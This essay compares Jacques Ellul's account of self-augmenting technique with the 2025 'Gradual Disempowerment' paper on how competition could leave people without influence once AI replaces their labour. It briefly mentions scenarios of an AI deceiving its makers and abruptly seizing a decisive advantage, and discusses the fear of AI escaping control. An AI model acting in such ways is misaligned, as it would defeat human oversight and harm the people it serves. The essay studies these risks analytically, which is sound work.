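# Ellul's Self-Augmenting Technique and the Gradual Disempowerment Argument

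## What Ellul and the gradual disempowerment authors set out to explain

In *The Technological Society* (1954, translated into English in 1964), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that modern societies had lost control of their own methods. He held that once people look for the most efficient way of doing everything, the efficient ways accumulate, drive out the others and come to set the terms on which everyone lives. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument about artificial intelligence (AI) in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and in both arguments no one intends the result. They argued that firms, governments and the makers of culture will each find it advantageous to replace people with AI, and that these replacements together could leave people with no influence over the societies they live in.

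### Ellul and the meaning of technique

Ellul (1912–1994) grew up poor in Bordeaux, with a father who was often out of work. According to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, he read Karl Marx in 1930 and felt he finally understood why. He later rejected communism, but Marx remained the main influence on his sociology. He became a Protestant in the same years and wrote theology as a layman for the rest of his life. The Vichy government dismissed him from his teaching post in 1940, and he worked with the Resistance. From 1944 until he retired in 1980, he taught the history and sociology of institutions at the University of Bordeaux. He also sat on the city council for less than a year and came away convinced that a politician can do nothing against a bureaucracy. That conviction matters for his later argument because it made him distrust political action, the remedy most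 readers would think of first.

The book came out in Paris as *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (roughly, "technique, or the stake of the century") and attracted little attention. In 1961 the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended it to the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in Santa Barbara, California. In *Technique and Control*, a study of Ellul's sociology, Elwell (2026) traces how it then reached the publisher Alfred A. Knopf. Knopf, who had taken to calling the project "Knopf's folly", published John Wilkinson's translation in 1964 with a foreword by the sociologist Robert K. Merton.

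The English title is a little misleading, because the book covers much more than technology. Ellul defines technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency". By absolute he means as efficient as the knowledge of the time allows, and he includes methods from every kind of work, government and private life. Machines are a small part of this. An economic plan is a technique, even though drawing one up is purely intellectual work, and Ellul also finds techniques in propaganda, army administration and swimming.

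Standardized testing in American schools, an example from The New Atlantis, shows the kind of process Ellul wanted to explain, which doesn't require machines. Once the tests are in place, everyone involved works on better ways to meet the standard and loses sight of what schooling is for. Laws, officials, test publishers and data analysts come to support the tests, and families and teachers have little say over any of them.

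Ellul's definition depends largely on the words "rationally arrived at." A swordsmith in Bechuanaland had a good method, but he chose the form of his sword without calculation. The ethnologist André Leroi-Gourhan was engaged in a different kind of activity when he tabulated the efficiency of Zulu swords and arrows by the standards of modern weaponry. Ellul calls work like the smith's a technical operation and thinks it is as old as humanity. The technical phenomenon, in his terms, begins when people deliberately compare methods, calculate which is best, and extend the habit to fields they had left to custom or instinct. One method then replaces the many that people had used for the same task.

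Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, thought Ellul's concept of technique too broad when a conference in Santa Barbara discussed a summary of it in 1962. The complaint has some force, because Ellul applies the word to both shaving and the Normandy landings, and a term that covers both may not explain much about either. Ellul also makes efficiency part of the definition, so the claim that technique is efficient is circular. Two other claims need evidence. The first, which Ellul calls the automatism of technical choice, is that people adopt the most efficient method without really choosing it. The second, self-augmentation, is that technique grows out of its own earlier state with almost no decisive human intervention.

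### The 2025 paper and the accounts it opposed

Jan Kulveit works at Charles University in Prague and Raymond Douglas at Telic Research. Their co-authors, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, are affiliated with institutions including a government research agency, a forecasting platform, and the universities of Montreal and Toronto.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that most discussion of catastrophic risk from AI concerns two scenarios. In one, people deliberately misuse AI, for cyberattacks or new biological weapons. In the other, an AI system whose aims differ from those of its makers acts abruptly to secure a decisive advantage, perhaps after deceiving them for a time. The paper considers a third scenario, in which capabilities rise gradually, no system plots anything, and each one does roughly what its users ask. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could still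 lose their influence, because institutions would stop needing them. If that is right, teaching AI systems to follow their designers' intentions, which is the aim of much technical safety research, does not remove the danger.

Their argument depends on extending the term "alignment" from AI to societal systems, which are large structures, such as an economy, a culture or a state, that people act in and that shape their future. In AI research, the term commonly refers to the fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Kulveit and colleagues define the alignment of a societal system as the degree to which it satisfies what people want, individually or collectively.

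They illustrate it with coffee. A customer in a rich country can rely on finding a cup because farmers, shippers and baristas keep a long production chain going, mostly out of self-interest. She can pay for it because she too usually has work to sell. The economy serves her even though hardly anyone in the chain set out to look after her.

The authors claim only that present societies are fairly well aligned in this sense, in large part because economies, cultures and states depend on human labour and thought. They call this dependence implicit alignment. They distinguish alignment from justice and decline to judge whether present systems are ethical, and they grant that the coffee trade has monopolies and other market failures.

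Ellul's work raises a problem with the phrase "what people want". Propaganda and advertising are techniques in his sense, and their purpose is to fit people to the society they live in. Merton's foreword describes the result as a society in which people must be content with what they are required to like. Such a society might count as fairly well aligned under the definition just given. Kulveit and colleagues see part of the problem. They concede that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them, and reply that one can still study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. The reply is reasonable, but it changes the measure from what people want to what is good for them, and the two can differ.

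### A result that nobody wants

Both works try to explain how an outcome that no one wants can follow from steps that each person has reason to take. Merton wrote of technique, as Ellul describes it, that "no one wills it or arranges that it be so". Kulveit and colleagues attribute the loss of human influence to people and institutions "following their local incentives", meaning the rewards and penalties that each faces separately.

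*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026), a critique of gradual accounts of AI risk, uses the everyday example of a bank run to illustrate the self-fulfilling prophecy, an idea it takes from Merton, who also introduced Ellul to American readers. Suppose a rumour spreads that a bank is about to fail. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw their money has good reason to withdraw hers first, even if she thinks the bank is sound. When enough depositors reason this way, the bank does fail, and most of them are worse off than if they had all left their money in.

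A bank run is only a limited comparison, because it is quick and depends on what people believe about one another. The processes that Ellul and the 2025 authors describe are slow, and they could carry along people who held no false beliefs. Ellul gives an example closer to his meaning, quoting an atomic scientist who said he stayed at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, because it had a special microscope that existed nowhere else. A state that controls such instruments can staff a weapons programme with people whose motives are as innocent as wanting to use a good microscope.

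"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) presents rivalry as the main reason decisions pass from people to AI. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses ground to one that gives those decisions to a faster and cheaper AI system, and states face the same pressure from other states. "Efficiency selection" is a convenient label for this mechanism, in which a more efficient method spreads because those who use it outcompete those who do not. The paper's own term, "competitive pressure", is broader, since a firm may give in to pressure long before any competitor has driven it out of business.

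Critics charge arguments like these with technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely dictates social change. Jedlička, citing the political scientist Allan Dafoe, distinguishes a strong form, in which technology determines how society changes, from a weaker form, in which each influences the other but technology has more influence. He considers the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues "essentially technologically deterministic", partly because every feedback in it makes matters worse. The charge against Ellul is older, and Elwell describes it as standard among academics.

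Ellul answered the charge of fatalism in his foreword to the American edition of *The Technological Society*. He said he had studied large groups and major trends, and that individual acts are not visible at that level. His forecast was a probability, which events might prove false. It would come true if people gave up responsibility for their values and thought only of adapting and succeeding. Because the forecast is conditional, it is not fatalistic. But the book's last chapter opens by saying of the technical world that it is "vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided", and it is hard to see how Ellul could have meant both claims without qualification.

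*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is more consistent on this point than Ellul. It states plainly that intervention is still possible and devotes a good part of its length to measures that might help, including taxes on AI-generated revenue and rules requiring human oversight of critical decisions. In its scenario, competition among firms and states drives the process, and AI makes people dispensable. If the label fits the paper, it fits in the weaker form.

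Nothing in "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests that its argument came from Ellul. Its reference list has no entry for him, although it includes Dafoe's work on determinism and a book by Marshall McLuhan, another theorist of technology from Ellul's time. This report therefore compares the two arguments without claiming that one influenced the other.

The two works also start from different assumptions about whether people are still useful. In Ellul's society, people lose their freedom while they are still useful as technicians, officials, voters and consumers, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear what follows when people are no longer useful.

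Two questions show how far the arguments agree. The first is whether the more efficient method wins without anyone choosing it. Ellul thinks that people accept whichever method calculation shows to be more efficient, while "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) expects those who hold out to lose to their rivals. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the other. The second question is whether technical progress generates itself or depends on decisions about money and research that people could make differently.

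The two works disagree most on the third question, whether people had control while institutions still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues have to answer yes, at least in part, because people can only lose influence they once had. Ellul's answer is close to no. If he is right, the need for human labour protected people much less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

The last question is whether a society can refuse a technique that works. Kulveit and colleagues think a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI to keep its people in charge may be outweighed by countries that do not, so they believe refusal depends on many governments acting together. Ellul looked instead to individuals who become aware of what technique is doing to them and resist it in their own work and lives, though he admitted he did not yet know how they would do so.

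## Ellul's case: technique selects and enlarges itself

Ellul answers the first two of these questions in the second chapter of *The Technological Society*. He describes the features that he thinks set modern technique apart from every earlier kind (pages 79 to 147 of the 1964 American edition). The argument depends mostly on two of them, automatism (how methods spread) and self-augmentation (where new methods come from).

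Automatism and self-augmentation could each hold without the other, though Ellul's prose makes them easy to confuse. A society might adopt every efficient method it heard of while inventing hardly anything itself, or it might produce thousands of inventions and reject most of them. Evidence that governments decide which research to fund would therefore count against self-augmentation but would not affect the case for automatism.

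### The limits on older techniques

Ellul leads up to both claims by drawing a contrast with earlier societies, in which techniques had limits. Heystee (2023) describes these limits in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*. People applied techniques in a few narrow areas of life and left the rest to custom. They used the means they had and made little effort to perfect them. Techniques also stayed local, because strong, closed social groups had little to do with one another. Ellul thinks that under those conditions people could fit their techniques to the life they wanted to lead (p. 72).

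Institutions did much to hold technique back. Elwell recounts that the medieval Church judged a technique by religious standards more than by whether it worked, while guilds guarded their manufacturing secrets and forbade their members to use some available innovations. These restraints weakened in the eighteenth century. In England, landowners fenced off the common land where villagers had grown food and grazed animals, and many villagers moved to crowded towns where their old communities no longer supported or constrained them. Ellul calls this loosening of society its plasticity. He lists four other conditions that happened to coincide with it: long technical experience, a growing population, an economy that could absorb change, and a clear intention to improve methods (p. 47).

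Heystee stresses that Ellul saw this as happenstance rather than destiny. For most of history, on Ellul's own account, the efficient method did not win automatically, because a priest or a guild could stop it. He can therefore claim automatism only for societies in which those restraints have gone.

### Automatism

Ellul begins with a slogan from industrial engineering, "the one best way" (p. 79). He says that once engineers have measured every available method of doing a job and one plainly gives the best result, nobody chooses it, any more than a person chooses whether 4 is greater than 3. Whoever seems to decide is only "a device for recording effects and results obtained by various techniques" (p. 80), and a machine could do the same. Similarly, he says that a surgical operation that used to be impossible is no longer a matter of choice once surgeons can perform it. This example is weaker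 than the arithmetic, because patients do refuse operations. Ellul could more fairly have said that a hospital would have to explain why it declined to offer the operation.

The comparison with arithmetic works only where there is a single scale. A method of farming may yield more per acre but less per worker, or more this year but less in ten years' time, so someone has to decide which figure matters. Ellul saw this difficulty. He mentions industrialists who concentrated production in huge plants and later began to break them up, and firms that gave up the highest output to get a steadier one. He says people in such cases only appear to be choosing, when they have merely found that the first method was less efficient from another point of view (p. 80). This doesn't fully answer the objection, since people can't calculate which point of view to take. It does show that he would handle most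 counterexamples by looking for a second kind of efficiency behind any refusal of the first.

The claim is more convincing in light of how organizations make decisions. In Elwell's description, a technician breaks a task into steps, lists the available means, estimates each one's cost and likelihood of success, picks the most efficient, and sends the recommendation and analysis to a supervisor. The supervisor can still say no, but she has to weigh something unquantified, such as a worry about morale or a liking for the old way, against a page of figures, in an organization that exists to reach its goals efficiently. On this reading, automatism is the claim that the burden of proof falls on whoever would reject the most efficient option. According to The New Atlantis, Ellul similarly asks whether people can truly deliberate about the future when "the scales seem rigged" in favour of technical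 advance.

Heystee reads the claim more strictly. He writes that work is not technical to the extent that the person doing it makes a meaningful choice. In his account, people still make such choices, but modern society systematically shuts these choices out, and they have less and less effect. The strict reading is hard to fault because it is partly true by definition. If every meaningful choice counts as non-technical, then technical decisions must be automatic, just as technique is efficient by definition. Only Heystee's second claim, that meaningful choices are losing their effect, could turn out to be false.

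Ellul mentions a large class of cases in which the better method loses. Firms buy the patents on new machines and leave them unused, because a faster machine would make the old one worthless before it had paid for itself (pp. 81–82). He takes the point from communist critics of capitalism and from the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who thought that business held industry back. Ellul is interested in how widely these cases are condemned, and doesn't treat them as refutations. He adds the case of a union leader who called productivity a scourge in times of recession and provoked a storm of protest (p. 81). These reactions are good evidence about attitudes, which matter to his argument. But the patent owners did keep better machines out of use, so the cases are poor evidence that the best method "asserts itself inescapably".

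Automatism's second aspect concerns what happens when a technique meets ways of acting that are not techniques, such as custom, personal flair or moral scruple. Ellul claims that technical activity eliminates these or turns them into techniques, without anyone intending it (p. 83). In politics, for example, statesmen used to rely on tact, experience and luck. Lenin, as Ellul tells it, worked out a method of political action that people of ordinary talent could apply. A politician of genius might still beat the method now and then, but on average it gave better and more reliable results.

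### The dilemma on page 84

This second aspect leads to the chapter's most important passage, in which Ellul considers what a person can do when others have started using a technique.

1. A person or group wants something that others are also trying to get, and some of those others use a technique to get it.
2. Traditional, personal, moral and empirical means cannot match the results of the technique.
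3. Anyone who keeps the freedom to use such means enters the contest all the same, and loses it.
4. Anyone who adopts the technique can win, but only by submitting to it for good.
5. The person who goes on choosing is defeated, and the person who wins has given up choosing. In effect, Ellul concludes, neither has any freedom of choice.

This is an argument from competition. A person who refuses a technique may see correctly what he would give up by adopting it, but he still loses to rivals who adopt it. Ellul uses the word "automatism" both for this and for the comparison of 3 with 4, but they are different mechanisms. In the arithmetic case people accept the result of a calculation, whereas in the dilemma competition selects for efficiency almost regardless of what people think of it. Ellul is therefore closer to "Gradual Disempowerment" than his remarks about recording devices suggest.

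Ellul illustrates the dilemma with propaganda. Serge Chakotin, a Russian biologist who had worked against the Nazis in Germany and studied their methods of persuasion, held that only propaganda could counter propaganda. Ellul agrees, and he thinks that appealing to culture or religion instead, or educating the public, is useless. He extends the point to whole countries, which he thinks can meet a technical challenge only by technical means.

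The victory Ellul predicts for whoever accepts a technique lasts only until the loser accepts it too. Suppose two parties share the vote about equally while both campaign by honest argument. If one of them turns to propaganda, it wins. The other then has every reason to follow, and when it does, the vote returns to roughly where it was. Both parties now run propaganda, and either would lose if it stopped alone. People have then given up their freedom of choice and lost the advantage they gave it up for. This conclusion is bleaker than Ellul's, and it follows from his own premises.

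Those premises are demanding. The technique must be so much better that no amount of skill, loyalty or local knowledge makes up the difference. Defeat must be so bad that nobody could sensibly accept it, although a family farm that wants only to survive may manage to while earning less than its neighbours. The rivals must be unable to agree to hold back. There must also be a rival in the first place, since a guild that controlled a town's trade could forbid its members a faster method for as long as no outsider could sell there. A family deciding how to cook its dinner competes with nobody, so the dilemma does not arise. If the family buys a faster oven anyway, Ellul has to explain the purchase by its members' beliefs about efficiency or by their tastes.

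### Self-augmentation

Automatism explains why a method spreads once somebody has it. To explain where new methods come from, Ellul starts with ordinary people at work (p. 85). Modern people, he says, are so enthusiastic about technique and so sure of its superiority that everyone, in every trade, looks for improvements. Most of the improvements are tiny, such as a mechanic altering a valve or a clerk redesigning a form. They add up until a large step becomes possible, and almost anyone who took up the problem would solve it. Ellul calls this an "anonymous accretion of conditions" and thinks the vision of a Newton is no longer decisive (p. 86).

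Ellul supports this account by pointing to simultaneous invention, in which researchers in different countries reach the same results at about the same time. The telephone is a familiar case, though not one of his. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both had papers for it filed at the United States patent office on the same day in 1876. If Bell had fallen ill that winter, people would probably have had telephones at about the same date. This shows that the individual inventor is dispensable, but not that inventors as a group are, or the people who pay them. Both Bell and Gray had backers who wanted a better telegraph.

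Ellul also concludes that technical progress now needs trained competence, which almost anyone can acquire, and makes little use of what is exceptional in a person (pp. 92–93). His technicians can so replace one another, but nothing in the chapter suggests that a machine could replace all of them, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

New methods also come from other fields. Elwell's example is the joint-stock company, a financial innovation that led to advances in manufacturing and transport. Ellul's example is again propaganda. Broadcasting, psychology, commercial advertising and authoritarian government developed for separate reasons, and together they produced a new technique (p. 91). Ellul thinks such combinations come about almost without anyone's deliberate will. The "almost" matters because somebody had to combine radio and psychology, and ministries of propaganda did so on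 purpose.

The last source of growth Ellul identifies is the trouble that techniques cause. His example is the kitchen sink disposal unit, which grinds up food scraps and washes them down the drain. The unit is clean and convenient for the household, but the waste ends up in the river, where bacteria use up oxygen as they break it down. When enough households have units, the oxygen runs short. People downstream still need to drink the water, so engineers must find a way to purify the river, and Ellul asks how they are going to put oxygen into it. Nobody set out to create an industry that oxygenates rivers, yet everyone involved had a good reason for the step they took.

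Ellul's conclusion that technique raises problems that only technique can solve (p. 92) is too strong. The town could save the river by forbidding disposal units, and people could go back to putting their scraps in a bin. To rule this out, Ellul has to argue from automatism that households will not give up a convenience that works, and that an official who asked them to would look like an enemy of progress. This part of self-augmentation therefore depends on automatism, because the river needs oxygen only if people have adopted the units and mean to keep them. Combining methods from different fields does not depend on automatism in the same way, since an inventor can combine two methods that hardly anyone uses.

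### The two laws

On page 89 Ellul condenses self-augmentation into two laws. First, technical progress is irreversible within a given civilization. Second, it tends to follow a geometric rather than an arithmetic progression.

When Ellul calls technical progress irreversible, he means that the whole body of methods keeps growing, even though people abandon individual methods whenever they find better ones. The one exception he allows is the collapse of a civilization, after which the next society may lose some of the techniques.

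The second law depends on the difference between arithmetic and geometric progressions. An arithmetic progression adds the same amount at each step, as in 2, 4, 6, 8. A geometric progression multiplies by the same factor, as in 2, 4, 8, 16. If there are T techniques at one step, there are T + a at the next in the arithmetic case and rT in the geometric case, where a and r are fixed and r is greater than 1. In the geometric case, the size of each increase depends on how many techniques already exist, which is a precise way of saying that technique grows out of its own earlier state.

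Ellul expects such growth because the more techniques there are, the more ways people have to combine them. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of techniques roughly quadruples the number of pairs. This is a sound reason to think that invention could speed up, but it does not establish a geometric progression. If a fixed share of the possible pairs were useful at each step, the number of techniques would grow faster than any geometric progression, but if the useful share fell quickly enough, growth could be arithmetic or stop. Most combinations are presumably worthless. Ellul also gives no rule for counting techniques, so anyone testing the law has to choose a measure first.

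He qualifies the laws (p. 90), saying they hold for the ensemble, meaning all techniques taken together, and not for each technique. A single technique may stall for decades or reach a limit. Builders of sailing ships could run out of improvements while transport as a whole kept getting faster. The qualification is reasonable, but it makes the laws harder to refute, because a defender can answer every case of stagnation by pointing to progress somewhere else. It also makes them less useful, because they can't be used to forecast any particular field. And it weakens what irreversibility implies for politics, since a country could give up one dangerous technique and keep developing the rest without breaking the first law.

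### Monism, linking and autonomy

The rest of the chapter describes four more features. One is universalism, the spread of technique to every country and every part of life. The other three are more relevant to whether people could steer the process.

Monism is the claim that techniques form a single whole with the same character throughout, so that people cannot keep the good ones and drop the bad (pp. 94–111). Ellul argues that a technique is already a way of using things, and so rejects the common view that it is neutral and everything depends on how people use it. A careless driver makes bad use of a car only in the sense that he fails to get out of it what a competent driver would (p. 98). Ellul's better example is a police force that wants to be certain of catching criminals, which has a reason to keep watch on everybody (p. 100) even if all its officers are decent people. According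 to the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique*, it therefore does not much matter whether people learn to use a given technique rightly, because they would need to change their habits or values as a whole. The police example supports a modest version of monism, in which methods create pressures that good intentions cannot remove. It does not show that people must take all techniques or none, since many countries restrict what their police may record and still use fingerprints.

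Ellul uses the linking of techniques to mean that one technique makes another necessary (pp. 111–116). The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. James Hargreaves met the shortage with the spinning jenny, which led to more yarn than the weavers could use, so Edmund Cartwright built a power loom (p. 112). Each machine moved the bottleneck to another stage of production. No one suffered harm that needed repair, unlike in the case of the polluted river. Ellul traces the chain from the machines to the organization of labour, banking, transport and the growth of cities. However, about thirty years passed between the flying shuttle and the jenny, so "necessary" cannot mean that the next invention had to come soon.

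The boldest of these claims is that technique is autonomous (pp. 133–147). Ellul starts from Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who timed workers' movements and treated the factory as a closed organism with its own ends. He then extends the idea to society. In his view, technique is still bound by the laws of physics and biology but no longer by morality, politics or the economy, and changes in technique change all three (pp. 133–134). He compares people to a token dropped into a slot machine, because they start the process and have no further part in it (p. 135). He also considers them a source of error, because their moods and judgments are unpredictable.

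Heystee applies this to the fear that an AI system might escape control, which he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and with advocacy groups such as the Center for AI Safety. He defines "out of control" as acting against human interests or purposes with no obvious way of being brought back under them. He argues that the technological society already meets this definition because it pursues efficiency and not human ends. But a society that does not aim at human interests may still serve many of them, as the coffee trade serves a customer who wants a cup. Heystee would need to show that the pursuit of efficiency works against people, and not only that society aims at something other than their interests.

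### Is technique an agent?

Throughout the chapter, Ellul writes that technique selects, demands and eliminates, and on page 138 that it must reduce man to a technical animal. The obvious objection is that he treats an abstraction as an agent. Technique is a collection of methods, and methods do not want or decide anything. If he means this language literally, he believes in a kind of spirit that no one has observed. If he means it figuratively, he needs to explain who does the selecting and demanding. Readers could then ask what those people gain by it and whether they might stop.

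Heystee concedes that Ellul often seems to "hypostasize" technique, or treat an idea as a thing that exists on its own. But he says Ellul does not mean this literally, since technique exists only where people practise it or machines carry it out. Where Ellul writes about what technique does, Heystee's own summary tries to describe people performing technical operations. He admits that he cannot always do this, especially when discussing autonomy.

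Ellul's text answers much of the objection that he treats technique as an agent. An agent has aims, but he says that the evolution of techniques has become "exclusively causal" and "loses all finality" (p. 93), meaning that one technique leads to the next without any purpose. He also names a human cause, which is that nearly everyone shares the enthusiasm for technique and contributes to the effort (p. 85). Much later in the book, in a passage that the International Jacques Ellul Society (2024) selected for a discussion group, he calls the technical phenomenon impersonal and denies that people's encirclement by technique results from anyone's plot or plan (p. 387). He does invite the misreading, though, when he writes that one may speak of technique as having its own substance and a life independent of our power of decision (p. 93).

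A fair way to assess Ellul is to restate each of his claims as a claim about people and see how much of its meaning is kept. Automatism can be restated well: people who have agreed to judge by efficiency accept the result of the calculation, and people who refuse lose to those who do. The example of the sink is already about households and engineers. Even the technical animal can be described in terms of managers, who redesign work so that workers' moods and opinions affect it less, because variation costs money. The claim that nothing outside technique directs it is much harder to restate, since managers, ministers and investors are outside technique in any ordinary sense, and they regularly give directions.

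The translation also brings back some of the people Ellul's grammar leaves out. In his first chapter he says that capitalists favoured technique because it made money and the state because it increased its power, while many of the workers who suffered from it were against it (pp. 53–54). Elwell adds that technique gives great power to the elites who dominate large institutions. Working people accepted it later, he explains, after unions, protests and reforms had won them shorter hours, better food and more goods to buy. So although no one directs the process, people with definite interests promoted it at the beginning, and those who opposed it lost.

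Ellul can answer that the origins no longer matter once everyone takes part. But if people came to support technical progress because it brought them shorter hours and better food, they might withdraw their support if the benefits stopped. The thousands of small improvements Ellul describes on page 85 would then become fewer. Competition would still push people to adopt the efficient methods that remained, because the dilemma on page 84 holds even for rivals who have lost their enthusiasm.

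## The gradual disempowerment case: competition removes the people institutions depend on

Ellul argued that anyone who refuses an efficient technique loses to rivals who adopt it. Kulveit and colleagues start from much the same competition, but the technique they consider, AI, can do the work of the person who adopts it. A weaver who bought a faster loom still had to run it, whereas a firm may run well without the manager who hands her decisions to an AI system. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would follow if this happened in most jobs, including those that keep governments and cultures going.

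### Six claims

Their argument consists of six claims, each building on the ones before it.

1. At present, economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep the systems that way. People act on them deliberately, for example by voting, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI does more of the labour and thought, both of these safeguards weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
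4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do and so speed up the drift.
5. The systems influence one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If several systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes. In the extreme case they could not keep themselves alive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

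The argument depends mostly on two of these claims. The first is that institutions that no longer need people will stop giving them what they want. This is far from obvious, since people often look after those they have no use for. Pensioners in many countries live fairly well without working, but they vote, many have savings, and they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a society in which hardly anyone is useful in the way those workers are. The second claim is that the drift ends with people losing all influence. Institutions might instead become somewhat less responsive and stay at that level, and Kulveit and colleagues need the feedback between systems to rule this out.

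Gradual disempowerment can happen without any AI system wanting power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats gradual and sudden loss of control as separate dangers, and models the gradual kind step by step, from AI displacing workers to people losing their income and autonomy. Leading AI companies typically test their models for capabilities that could lead to sudden loss of control, but Chin does not include gradual loss of control among the dangers that motivate those tests. The omission is understandable, because a company tests one model at a time and there may be nothing wrong with any single model.

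### Explicit and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues use the coffee trade to introduce the idea of an aligned economy, and it also illustrates the two ways of keeping an economy aligned. One is explicit alignment, in which people act in order to change what the economy does. For example, a customer who dislikes how a company treats its farmers can buy from another company, join a boycott, or vote for a party that promises stricter import rules.

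On most mornings she gets her coffee without doing any of this, because she has wages to spend. Her employer pays her because customers want what she helps to make, and most of those customers also get their money from wages. This circle is an example of implicit alignment, which people easily overlook because they have never seen an economy without it.

If one customer loses her job, the café stays open for everyone else, and people who still have work pay for her unemployment benefit. If AI takes over nearly all the jobs, the café owner will still sell to whoever has money, but that may no longer be people who work for a living. The land where the coffee grew might earn more as the site of a data centre, so the coffee could disappear even if nobody meant coffee drinkers any harm.

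Explicit alignment depends partly on implicit alignment. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the boycotters had money to spend. Voting is a harder case for Kulveit and colleagues, because a government that needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their military service could still hold elections and obey the results. They doubt that it would, citing states that live on oil revenue. Their claim that both kinds of alignment weaken together is therefore close to self-evident for strikes and boycotts, but it needs historical evidence for votes.

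### The pressures in the economy

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that lead firms to replace people with AI, the most obvious of which is competition. Suppose two firms start out the same size. One has people review every important decision and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other leaves those decisions to an AI system and grows by 15 per cent. After twenty years the second firm is nearly two and a half times as large as the first, and the share of their combined business in which people review the important decisions has fallen from half to 29 per cent. Efficiency selection can therefore work through differences in growth, even if the slower firm makes a profit every year and never goes bankrupt.

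AI's scalability makes it hard for people to compete. A surgeon needs more than ten years of training, and a hospital can't copy her once she is trained. Once an AI system can do a job, its owner can run a thousand more copies for the price of the computing power and improve all of them at once. AI can therefore replace most of the people in an occupation without being better than the best of them.

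Governance gaps arise because firms change faster than the rules that apply to them. Employers in many countries pay a payroll tax on a clerk's wages but not on the software that replaces her, because legislators wrote the tax when only people did clerical work. A rule can also remain in force but lose its effect. If the law requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis, a clinic can comply by having one doctor sign four hundred a day, which is too many to review carefully.

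Anticipatory disinvestment means that people stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to make those skills worthless. If medical students think AI will be reading X-rays in ten years, fewer of them will train as radiologists. Hospitals then run short of radiologists and buy AI systems earlier than they otherwise would, perhaps before the systems are good enough. As in a bank run, expecting the event helps to bring it about.

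A monopoly would face only some of these pressures. It would have no rivals, but it could still save money by replacing its staff with copies of one AI system, and it would pay no payroll tax on the copies. Removing competition might therefore slow the replacement but would not end it.

### The pressures in culture

In culture, the first pressure is that AI is cheap and always available. An AI companion costs very little, never gets bored and can talk at three in the morning, when a friend may not have time. AI can also write a song or a bedtime story for one particular listener, which no human artist could afford to do. People who prefer these things need not be mistaken about what they enjoy.

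Network effects, in which a service becomes more useful as more people use it, add to the pressure. They also make whatever people leave behind less useful to those who remain. If half of someone's friends spend their evenings with AI companions, she has fewer people to go out with, which gives her a reason to stay in too. She might have preferred the old arrangement, but she can't restore it alone.

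The third pressure is slower and acts through culture. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a custom that ruined the people who practised it tended to die out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, depended on converts to replace their members and have almost disappeared. If AI systems came to produce and pass on most of culture, an idea could spread because they transmit it easily, even if it harmed the people who believed it. Tom Davidson, who is otherwise critical of the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks this is a great point. He agrees that culture has so far had to keep people alive and productive, and that it would no longer have to once AI made human labour obsolete.

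### The pressures on states

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. A ruler who treats them badly enough risks an empty treasury or soldiers who refuse to obey. Kulveit and colleagues think three pressures would lead governments to stop depending on people.

Geopolitical rivalry works much like competition between firms. If a government fears that its rival's AI can plan a military campaign in minutes, it won't want to wait for a committee of generals. Ellul made much the same point about rivalry between countries.

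Governments have reason to make administration more efficient even without a rival. An office that can settle a benefit claim in a minute instead of six weeks will have the support of nearly everyone who claims benefits, and a minister who objected would have to justify the longer wait. Politicians might gradually start asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and eventually what the existing law is, though they would still sign the laws themselves.

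AI also offers governments control over the public. Surveillance used to require many people. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 90,000 full-time staff to watch a population of 16 million, and a government that relies on so many people has to keep them loyal. AI could do most of the watching and sorting, without the personal ties to protesters that can weaken the loyalty of human staff. Of the three pressures on states, this is the only one where someone may well intend the public to lose influence.

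### How trouble spreads between systems

A firm that profits from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying for rules that favour more automation and on advertising that makes those rules popular. Money, votes and public opinion all carry influence from one system to another, whether or not the result is good for people. When most of the money came from human work and went to human workers, this influence often served human interests. Kulveit and colleagues see no reason why it should continue to do so if that changes.

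The connections between systems also make repairs difficult. The usual answer to lost wages is for the state to tax AI firms and pay everyone an income. That would replace the money, but people who once had both an employer and a vote would have only the vote, and they would depend on the government for everything they spend. David Duvenaud, a co-author, said in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that he expects many citizens to become something like full-time activists, because the only way to get richer would be to persuade the government to give their group more.

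In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit compares this kind of answer to a shell game, in which a trickster keeps moving a pea between cups. He has noticed it especially among people who specialize in one system. An economist, for example, may assume that the state will redistribute, although losing tax from wages could change how the state behaves. Each assumption may be sensible on its own, but the systems may fail together. Suppose three safeguards each have a one in ten chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. If a single cause, such as AI making human work unnecessary, makes them all fail, that chance could be as high as one in ten.

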